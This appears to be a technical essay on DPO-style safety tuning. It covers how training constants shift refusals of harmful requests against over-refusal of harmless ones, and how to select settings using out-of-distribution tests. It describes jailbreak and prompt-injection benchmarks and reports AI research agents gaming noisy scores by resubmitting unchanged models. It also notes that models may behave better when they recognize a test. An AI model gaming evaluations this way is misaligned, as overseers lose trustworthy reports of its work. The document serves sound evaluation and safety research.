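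Averaging over types of attack can hide just as much. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, measured how often Llama-2-7B gave unsafe responses to harmful requests, first after fine-tuning on safe answers and then after DPO:

| Type of request | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| Unusual writing styles | 31.9% | 5.8% |
| Encoded text | 2.7% | 2.7% |
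| Other languages | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| Average | 26.0% | 9.1% |

DPO cut the average by almost two-thirds, yet the model still answered a quarter of the harmful requests in other languages.

Missing scores are another risk. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports that its judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety prompts in a chat benchmark, whatever response it was given. Eight of the project's earlier reports had averaged the scores for the other four prompts without mentioning that two were missing.

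### A loss can fall while the answers stay the same

Menezes and colleagues also report a case in which preference training appeared to succeed but produced no refusals in the team's tests. Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, complied with most harmful requests. The team built preference pairs from the model's own harmful answers, with a refusal as the chosen response, and ran DPO with β = 0.1. After 153 steps, reward accuracy was close to 100% and the average reward gap was 1.03. But when the model wrote its own answers, it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests and none of the four training prompts that the team checked.

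Menezes and colleagues call a reward gap of 1 "perfect", but the gap has no maximum, and a gap of 1.03 corresponds to only 74% confidence. Their other figures show that a gap of this size can mean little. The chosen responses had an average implicit reward of 0.85, so the rejected ones averaged −0.18. Dividing by β gives changes in log-probability of +8.5 and −1.8. The refusals therefore became about 5,000 times as probable as before, and the harmful answers about a sixth as probable.

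That may still not be enough, because DPO's reward gap can be positive while the rejected response remains more probable. If a refusal starts with a log-probability of −60 and the harmful answer with −40, they end at −51.5 and −41.8, and the harmful answer is still about 16,000 times as probable. An accuracy of 100% means only that the chosen response became more probable relative to the rejected one in every pair.

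Menezes and colleagues emphasize a different cause, which is that much of the improvement in training can come from late tokens, such as "help" after "I'm sorry, but I can't". During training, the model scores each token of a fixed response given the tokens before it. When the model writes freely, it reaches those late tokens only if it starts with "I'm sorry". If the probability of that opening rises from 1% to 40% and a compliant opening has the other 60%, a model that always picks the most likely token will still comply.

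The team tried only β = 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show that this value was wrong. The sample was also small, and zero refusals out of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 19%. Two other attempts with different pairs also failed to make the model safe. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, which has to raise the probability of the opening words, did work. The second-generation model trained this way refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests.

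Leaving out the reference model would make the training measure more informative. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for harmless prompts by subtracting the log-probability of a helpful response from that of a refusal. The same calculation on harmful prompts could have shown that Manacá's refusals were still much less likely than compliant responses. Researchers would still need to read generated answers, because this calculation, like the training measure, scores fixed responses, and total log-probability favours short ones.

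Preference training can make a model refuse less often. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), many training pairs contained two refusals, one preferred to the other. As the DPO loss fell, both the preferred and dispreferred refusals became less likely, and some of their probability shifted to compliant answers. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on test prompts.

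### Cases where safety training carried over

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO struggles to generalize beyond its training distribution. Two studies that tested specific kinds of new input found better results.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built Egida, a dataset of 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics, and rewrote the requests in 20 attack styles. They kept nine styles and three of the nine broad topic groups out of training. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they paired the model's own unsafe answers with safe ones and ran DPO. Attack success on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10% to 30%, and for most models, most of that drop came from the first 2,000 pairs.

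For Llama-3.1-8B, success rates differed much more between attack styles than between topics, so a test that varies only the topic would miss most of the variation. The most effective styles also differed between models. Training on more pairs helped more than training on more styles or topics, which made little difference. The automatic judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, so low success rates are imprecise.

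Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, studied prompts that contain several questions, only one of them harmful. They trained on 500 prompts of five questions each and tested on prompts of 12, with new harmful questions and, in the main test, maths problems in place of general instructions. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful question:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
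|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 28.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In a separate test on Llama, DPO reduced failures to zero with every kind of harmless question, including kinds absent from training. With 100 harmful questions per test, a true failure rate of up to about 4% could still produce zero failures. Accuracy on the maths problems changed by about two points at most, so the models hadn't started refusing every such prompt. But the training data contained the multi-question format, so the study shows transfer to new content within that type of attack, not to new types of attack.

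DPO beat supervised fine-tuning here, the reverse of the Manacá result. A likely reason is that Llama and Phi already refused almost all of these questions when they were asked alone, so DPO only had to extend a probable response to a new format. Manacá, by contrast, almost never refused initially.

Neither study varied a loss hyperparameter, so they show that DPO can generalize to new harmful requests, but not which β generalizes best. Transfer also isn't guaranteed, since training on cybercrime gave weak results on violent requests.

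### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass all of these safety tests. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model rejects a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A typical example is refusing to explain how to kill a computer process.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama-3.1-70B, their safest model, refused over 20% of them after training on about 4,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B stayed stable with that many pairs, but with 50,000 it refused up to 35% of the full set and 70% of the hard subset. The large models had ten times the learning rate of the small ones, which may have contributed to Llama-3.1-70B's early rise in refusals. But Qwen-2.5-72B had the same high learning rate, and its refusals barely changed even with 100,000 pairs.

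*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. DPO appears to have raised the share of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2% on WildChat, a set of real conversations, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. A developer who looked only at safety would have chosen a model trained on pairs selected another way, which reached 100% safety but answered as few as 51.8% of the harmless prompts.

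Reducing over-refusal doesn't always cause an equal increase in compliance with harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues varied the share of general-purpose examples in their supervised safety training from 10% to 60%. Raising the share from 10% to 40% cut over-refusal from 32.4% to 8.8%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 16 out of 16 to 15 out of 16.

### How a constant could move both error rates

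A setting that pushes harder towards refusal on the training pairs probably also does so on prompts that resemble them. Suppose that training adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing on three kinds of prompt:

| Added log-odds | Familiar harmful request | Unfamiliar harmful request | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% refused | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

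A lower β in DPO or a larger γ in SimPO could plausibly produce the larger shift, and label smoothing a smaller one. The settings in the last two rows perform almost equally on familiar harmful requests, and the slightly better one refuses half of the harmless lookalikes. It is also safer on unfamiliar harmful requests, so which setting is worse out of distribution depends on whether refusing harmless requests or complying with harmful ones matters more.

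This is only an illustration. Training pairs that prefer a helpful answer over a refusal on harmless prompts would have the opposite effect, and a stronger setting might then reduce both errors. Few experiments can test this, since most safety studies hold β fixed, often at 0.1, as *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) does.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, using different values of β. They then measured how often it answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones, using four sets of new harmful prompts and two of harmless ones, including XSTest and OR-Bench. At β = 0.01, the DPO model's responses deteriorated so badly that its rate of harmful answers no longer measured safety. Across the values tested, changing β didn't predictably control how far DPO moved the model from the reference model.

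The collapse supports the warning about very loose settings, but the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, far above those in most of the DPO runs described earlier. Higher rates usually work when training updates only a small set of added weights, as it did here, but a lower rate might still have prevented the collapse. Like Ahrabian and colleagues' sweep, this one has no scores on held-out prompts from its training dataset.

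Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO and IPO across eight models at default settings. DPO models gave few harmful answers but refused many harmless requests, while IPO models rarely over-refused but were only slightly safer than before. This fits the idea that a stronger push reduces harmful answers and increases over-refusal, since IPO's loss has a finite target and DPO's doesn't. However, the study compared two losses rather than two values of one constant.

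There is less evidence on margins. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO for safety training, adds a target margin to pairs in which one response is safe and the other unsafe. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the training objective. SafeDPO over-refused in the same comparison, but so did plain DPO. SafeDPO also relabels and discards some pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the margin contributed to the over-refusal.

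Cherednichenko and Klypa's own loss has a margin with the opposite sign:

Suan loss = −log σ(δ + τ) + β · (penalty for moving either response's probability away from the reference)

Here δ is the chosen response's lead in total log-probability. With τ = 1, a tied pair gets a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.73 for a SimPO margin of the same size, so training puts less weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The Suan paper credits this with reducing over-refusal and reports safety close to DPO's. But total log-probabilities often differ by tens, so a τ of 1 can affect only the closest pairs, and the penalty may account for most of the reduction. The comparison also used tuned constants for Suan but default settings for the other methods.

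A wider reward gap in training doesn't guarantee safer behaviour either. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the model "understood" each response in a safety dataset by how strongly the response depended on the prompt. They then split the dataset in half by how much the two responses in each pair differed on this estimate. The uneven half produced the larger reward gap, but Mistral-7B did worse after training on it than on the other half, by 1.3% on a test of harmful requests and 4% on XSTest. This comparison varied the training data rather than the loss.

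A training constant outside the preference loss can produce the expected trade-off between robustness to attacks and over-refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly suppresses the model's internal refusal signal during training so that the model learns to refuse without that signal. Suppressing it too rarely left the model vulnerable to attacks, while suppressing it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

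Hu and colleagues varied two constants in their own version of DPO, which weights a response's reasoning and final answer separately. Changing a scaling factor, which may correspond to β, from 0.05 to 0.5 left the average rate of unsafe responses between 0.57% and 0.69%. The learning rate mattered far more:

| Learning rate | Persuasion | Encoded text | Writing styles | Other languages | MMLU accuracy |
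|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 50.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 48.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 26.1% |

The highest rate gave the fewest unsafe responses to encoded requests and the most to requests in unusual writing styles and other languages. A developer who tested only encoded requests would have picked the worst model overall. Its MMLU accuracy had fallen almost to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have seemed safe on encoded requests because it could no longer decode them.

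## How should out-of-distribution checks be built into tuning?

A sweep over β, γ and the learning rate produces dozens of trained models, from which a developer must choose one. Choosing the model that scores best on familiar data works for unfamiliar inputs only if the models rank in the same order on both. The developer can avoid that assumption by comparing scores on shifted data, but a test set used to make the choice can no longer give an unbiased score.

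### Three rules for choosing a setting

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared three rules for selecting the hyperparameters of image classifiers. Each of their seven datasets had several domains, such as photos and cartoons of the same objects, and they tested the networks on a domain left out of training. For every training method, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and used each rule to pick one. The table gives the results for ordinary training, which minimizes the error over all the training examples.

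| Rule | How it picks a setting | What it assumes | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar validation | Best score on held-out examples from the training domains | New inputs resemble the training data | 67.0% |
| Leave one domain out | Best average score on training domains omitted in turn | Training and test domains come from one common pool | 63.8% |
| Test-domain selection | Best score on a sample of the test domain | The developer already has test data | 68.9% |

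In preference tuning, familiar validation means choosing β using new prompts from the training source. For leave-one-domain-out validation with preference pairs from three forums, a developer would train three models per setting, each without one forum, and score each model on the forum left out of its training. Choosing settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores and then reporting the winning score is test-domain selection.

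Leaving a domain out did worse than familiar validation, so shifted validation is not automatically better. Most of the gap comes from one synthetic dataset of coloured digits, in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Accuracy there was 52.0% with familiar validation and 34.2% with a domain left out. Without that dataset, the three averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Leaving a domain out may do worse partly because each candidate model trains on fewer domains than the final model, so the best setting for the candidates may not suit the final model.

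Test-domain selection scored highest, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods, because a developer with unlimited access to the test domain could train on it. They therefore allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per hyperparameter combination, and did not allow early stopping. Even so, the selection rule changed which method looked better. Invariant risk minimization, which is meant to ignore features whose meaning changes between domains, scored 1.0 point below ordinary training when validated on familiar domains and 0.3 points above it with test-domain selection.

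"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a training method is incomplete without a rule for model selection. By that standard, a recommended β is incomplete unless developers also report the data they used to choose it.

### How much the best of 24 scores overstates

Suppose 24 settings are equally good, each with a true win rate of 50%. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The largest of 24 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring setting will report a win rate of about 53.4% for a model whose true rate is 50%.

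The true inflation is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is 3.4 × √(1 − ρ) points, which is 2.4 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.7 at ρ = 0.75.

If errors are independent, the inflation is 2.0 points with five settings instead of 24. A search like that of Ahrabian and colleagues, with 24 settings for SimPO and five for DPO, would therefore give SimPO a lead of about 1.4 points on 805 prompts even if the two losses were equally good.

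Noise can also lead to choosing the wrong setting. If one setting is truly 2 points better than the other 23, it scores highest only about a quarter of the time when errors are independent. Scoring the winner on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its performance but doesn't recover a better setting that was passed over. Using more prompts reduces both problems, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

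### A tuning procedure

The following steps put familiar and shifted data to separate uses.

1. Before training, divide the data into four parts: training pairs, familiar validation prompts, development shifts for choosing the setting, and locked shifts for a single test at the end.
2. Search the training pairs for text that overlaps with any of the test sets, and remove it.
3. Sweep β, γ and the learning rate together, widening the range if the best value lies at its edge.
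4. Train the promising settings with at least three random seeds.
5. Have every model write responses to the familiar prompts and the development shifts, and score them all with the same judge.
6. Discard settings whose familiar quality falls below a floor fixed in advance. From the rest, choose the one with the best result on its worst development shift.
7. Score the chosen model and the default setting on the locked shifts, once, and report the result whatever it is.
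8. Publish the scores of the whole sweep, with the rank correlation between familiar and shifted scores.

Step 5 relies on written responses because reward accuracy can rise while the win rate falls, and because DPO losses aren't comparable across values of β.

A model might be trained to summarize Reddit posts. News articles and legal documents could then be development shifts, and medical abstracts a locked one. The shifts should still call for the behaviour that the training pairs teach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the development tests but come from a different distribution. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a model that learned to resist pressure but still lies when told to hasn't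 failed to generalize.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. *Olmo 3* reports that complete validation and test splits of benchmarks were found in the data for one of the model's earlier training stages. Removing them substantially lowered the scores on some benchmarks. The GSM8K score rose, even though the whole benchmark had leaked, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

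#### Why sweep the constants together?

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested several settings of length-normalized DPO on UltraFeedback for *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for post-training Llama 3.1 models. The starting model averaged 55.7 on their development benchmarks.

| β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
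| 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |

A developer who varied only β, keeping three epochs and the higher learning rate, would have chosen a β of 15 and ended up with a model no better than the starting one. Training for one epoch with a β of 5 gave the best result in the table. The best learning rate also depended on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 5e-7 scored 1.6 points higher than 2e-7 with one mixture of preference pairs and 3.2 points lower with another. Changing the data therefore requires at least a small new sweep.

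#### The worst shift and the floor

Here is an invented example with three settings. The scores are win rates against the starting model, so a score below 50% means training made the responses worse.

| Setting | Familiar | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C | Mean of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 66 | 60 | 60 | 46 | 55.3 |
| b | 64 | 57 | 55 | 52 | 54.7 |
| c | 57 | 54 | 54 | 53 | 53.7 |

Setting a has the best familiar score and the best mean, but it makes the model worse on shift C. Choosing by the worst shift alone would select c, but the model trained with c has learned almost nothing. If the setting must also have a familiar score within 3 points of the best, c is ruled out and b is selected.

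Comparing every model with the starting model matters because, with raw scores, the hardest test set would be the worst shift for almost every setting, and the easier sets would have no influence on the choice of setting.

The worst-shift rule is noisier than averaging because it relies on a single score. With 500 prompts per shift, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so b and c can't be distinguished on shift C. The rule also underestimates performance. When the true win rate is the same on all three shifts, the lowest measured rate is about 1.9 points below it on average.

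A gentler option is the one that Chen and colleagues used. For each benchmark, they computed the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean over benchmarks. Closed fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so a method that closes 0.4 on both ranks higher. If a method scores at or below the baseline on any benchmark, its overall score is zero.

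The floor also needs a large test set. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability benchmarks fell entirely below the original model's. Two of the benchmarks had 200 items and the other had 300, so a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten methods they report scored lower than the original model on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They acknowledge that this check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. At an accuracy of around 70%, this kind of check would need about 3,600 prompts to catch a drop of 3 points, although comparing the two models prompt by prompt would need fewer.

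#### What the rank correlation can show

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the settings rank in the same order on familiar and shifted data, and −1 if the order is reversed. It varied widely in the long-context tests in *Olmo 3*, which used one benchmark, RULER, to develop its method for handling long inputs and kept another, HELMET, for the finished models. In the published scores for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.89 at an input length of 65,000 tokens but only 0.36 at 8,000. At the shorter length, six of the eight models scored within about 3 points of one another on RULER, so small differences decided their order.

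A sweep over β will often have the same problem. If the settings perform about equally well, noise alone pushes the correlation between their familiar and shifted scores towards zero, so a low correlation doesn't prove that there is a trade-off. It can be compared with the correlation between two seeds on the same familiar prompts. If the seeds correlate at only 0.3, then 0.3 is also about as high a correlation as one could expect between familiar and shifted scores.

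A learning rate that ruins the model ruins it on every test set. A few such runs can produce a high correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores even if the ranking reverses among the good settings, so it is worth computing the correlation both with and without those runs. Publishing only the good settings would repeat the mistake that Teney and colleagues criticized.

#### Which steps have precedents?

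| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Separate development and final tests | Practice in *Tülu 3*, in *Olmo 3*, and in the search by Chen and colleagues |
| Joint sweep of constants and learning rate | Practice in the grids of Meng and colleagues and Ahrabian and colleagues |
| Floor on other abilities | Practice in the search by Chen and colleagues |
| Several seeds | Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs; rare in other preference sweeps |
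| Choice by the worst development shift | Inference from averages that hide failures |
| Publication of the whole sweep and its rank correlation | Inference from the work on image classifiers |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits, which required training 45,900 networks. Unlike repeating runs with new seeds, this measures how much results vary by chance in the hyperparameter search as well as in training. None of the preference sweeps described here were repeated in this way.

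### What Tülu 3's unseen tests revealed

Lambert and colleagues split their benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite, and didn't look at unseen scores until they had finished their models. Each skill except safety has a test in both suites. The comparison below shows how scores changed when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning.

| Skill (development test → unseen test) | 8B: development | 8B: unseen | 70B: development | 70B: unseen |
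|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU → GPQA) | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard → AGIEval) | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Maths (MATH → DeepMind Mathematics) | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval → BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Instructions (IFEval → IFEval-OOD) | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The averages rose on both suites, so DPO generalized overall. But in six of the ten pairs, the development score and the unseen score moved in opposite directions. Several of those changes are under a point and could be noise. The maths results are harder to explain as noise, because scores rose 9 to 10 points on MATH but barely changed on the unseen test. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to formatting. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it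 on the unseen test, where it wasn't appropriate. This caused errors in extracting answers and often interfered with the models' reasoning.

Instruction following gave the clearest case of overfitting. IFEval checks 25 kinds of constraint, such as a required number of words, and the team wrote IFEval-OOD to test 52 different ones. Adding skill-specific synthetic data to the supervised stage raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, while its IFEval-OOD score went from 18.0 to 17.6. Adding real user conversations from WildChat raised IFEval by 2.7 points and lowered IFEval-OOD by 3.2. A developer who chose data by IFEval alone would have counted both additions as improvements.

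The comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models also depends on the suite. Tülu 3 led by 2.6 points on the development average at both 8B and 70B, but trailed on the unseen average by 2.2 points at 8B and 4.1 at 70B. Safety, which only the development suite covers, accounts for about a third of the lead. Lambert and colleagues caution that they can't know whether Meta used any of the "unseen" benchmarks in developing its models.

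Safety needed an unseen test more than any other skill. DPO raised the development average but lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts that try to persuade the model to break its rules, the 8B model's score dropped from 88.3 to 69.7 and the 70B model's from 93.7 to 69.0. Choosing by an average missed these losses, which a rule based on the worst result would have flagged.

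All of these comparisons are between training stages and datasets. The paper compares β values only on the development average, so its results don't show whether a different β would have done better on the unseen suite.

Later recipes also separated development evaluations from unseen ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a sweep of DPO hyperparameters on early checkpoints, in which the model needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3's Llama models. The team then scored the finished models on Tülu 3's unseen suite, excluding the coding tests. In *Olmo 3*, the developers admit that their held-out long-context suite overlaps with the development suite, though mostly in easy tasks that the models already solve almost perfectly.

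### Tests for an automated search

Automated search makes selection effects much larger, because software can try hundreds of settings where a human team would try a few dozen. Chen and colleagues had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, propose training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained and scored about 150 methods per failure. They knew the names of the three to five benchmarks they were trying to improve and received scores on them, but never saw a test question.

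The researchers hid a further benchmark for each failure from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods, so they count it as validation data. The final test was Petri, an audit in which one model invents new scenarios and converses with the trained model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. Nobody used the Petri scores for selection. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the original models in this audit for almost every failure and conversation length.

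When the agents could see only one benchmark, their methods stopped generalizing. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. The team closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test, but on two related tests it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of it, respectively. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods barely changed scores on the other benchmarks.

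A minimum level of helpfulness also proved necessary. In work by the team behind HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, methods had to comply with at least 58% of harmless requests to pass a check for over-refusal. Those that failed closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The worst cases complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Some agents exploited the noise in the scores. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A human developer who reruns a favourite setting until it scores best does the same. Scoring each setting by the average of all its runs, instead of by its best run, removes the incentive to rerun for luck.

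### Cost, and a way to sweep without retraining

Evaluating on extra test sets takes little compute compared with the training runs. DPO training for Tülu 3 took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs (80 GPU-hours) for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs (1,216 GPU-hours) for the 70B model. At those rates, a full grid of 24 combinations of β and γ, each run with three learning rates and three seeds, would require 216 runs and take about 17,000 GPU-hours for the 8B model or 263,000 for the 70B. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours for their whole study.

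Searching in two rounds reduces the compute needed. Running one seed for each of the 72 settings, then two more for each of the best six, takes 84 runs, or 6,720 GPU-hours for the 8B model. A random draw of 20 settings, as in the image experiments, would take even less compute. Lambert and colleagues compared losses on an early checkpoint with a small dataset, which saves money but assumes that the best setting carries over to the final data. For their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, they did little tuning and chose a low learning rate as a precaution.

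Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, offer a way to explore β with one trained model. It starts from the ideal solution behind DPO, in which a response's probability is π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), up to normalization. Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the exponent by λ. Because exp(r/β) is proportional to the ratio of the trained model π′ to the reference model, the solution for the new strength needs no new training:

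π′ at strength β/λ ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ π′(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]^λ

Normalizing this over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. At each step, both models produce logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, and the method mixes them:

mixed logits = λ · (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference model's logits)

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. A λ of 2 approximates training at half the β. Suppose the first word of an answer is either "Sorry" or "Sure". If the reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 20% and the trained model gives it 60%, mixing them with λ = 0.5 gives 38%, and λ = 2 gives 90%.

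In one demonstration, a 7-billion-parameter chat model asked for instructions on making a fake credit card gave a plan at λ = 0, a warning at λ = 1 and increasingly garbled text at λ = 10. Liu and colleagues found that mixed models behaved much like models retrained at the corresponding strength. Generation takes twice the time and memory because both models have to run, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising strengths and retraining only at those.

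After a single training run, a developer could generate responses at ten values of λ for every test set and see whether the best λ differs between familiar and shifted inputs.

The approximation assumes that training reached the ideal solution for its β, but real DPO runs usually stop well short of it. In Kruzhilov's runs with plain gradient descent, a very small β left the model close to its reference, the opposite of what mixing logits would predict. The method also can't imitate a different learning rate, and the derivation doesn't cover SimPO, which has no reference model. If the best λ differs between familiar and shifted prompts, that would therefore be a reason to retrain at both strengths and check whether the difference holds.

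### What the checks can't guarantee

Development shifts can be overfitted like any other data. Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit for two failures, deception and prompt injection, on methods from different points in the ranking. On the audit's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5 for deception, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and further gains on the development benchmarks brought little or no improvement in the audit. This pattern is tentative because only four methods were audited per failure, and small models may have reached their limit. It still suggests that a developer shouldn't give up much to gain the last point on a development shift.

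Limiting how often developers see the locked set's scores slows this kind of overfitting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it, so that small and possibly accidental differences can't influence the search. Even with both measures, a locked set becomes a development set once its results influence the next project. When the OLMo 2 team used Tülu 3's unseen suite, the suite and an account of where models tend to fail on it were already public.

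A locked set also covers only the shifts that someone thought of. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every selection rule makes an assumption about how new data relate to old, which no one can test in advance. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare. Even for a known failure, zero cases in 500 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, which is too high for behaviour that should be judged by its worst case. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, so in their audits of larger models Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognize one.

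Developers can use failures found after release as development shifts in the next sweep. They will then need a new locked set, preferably from people who had no part in choosing the hyperparameter setting.
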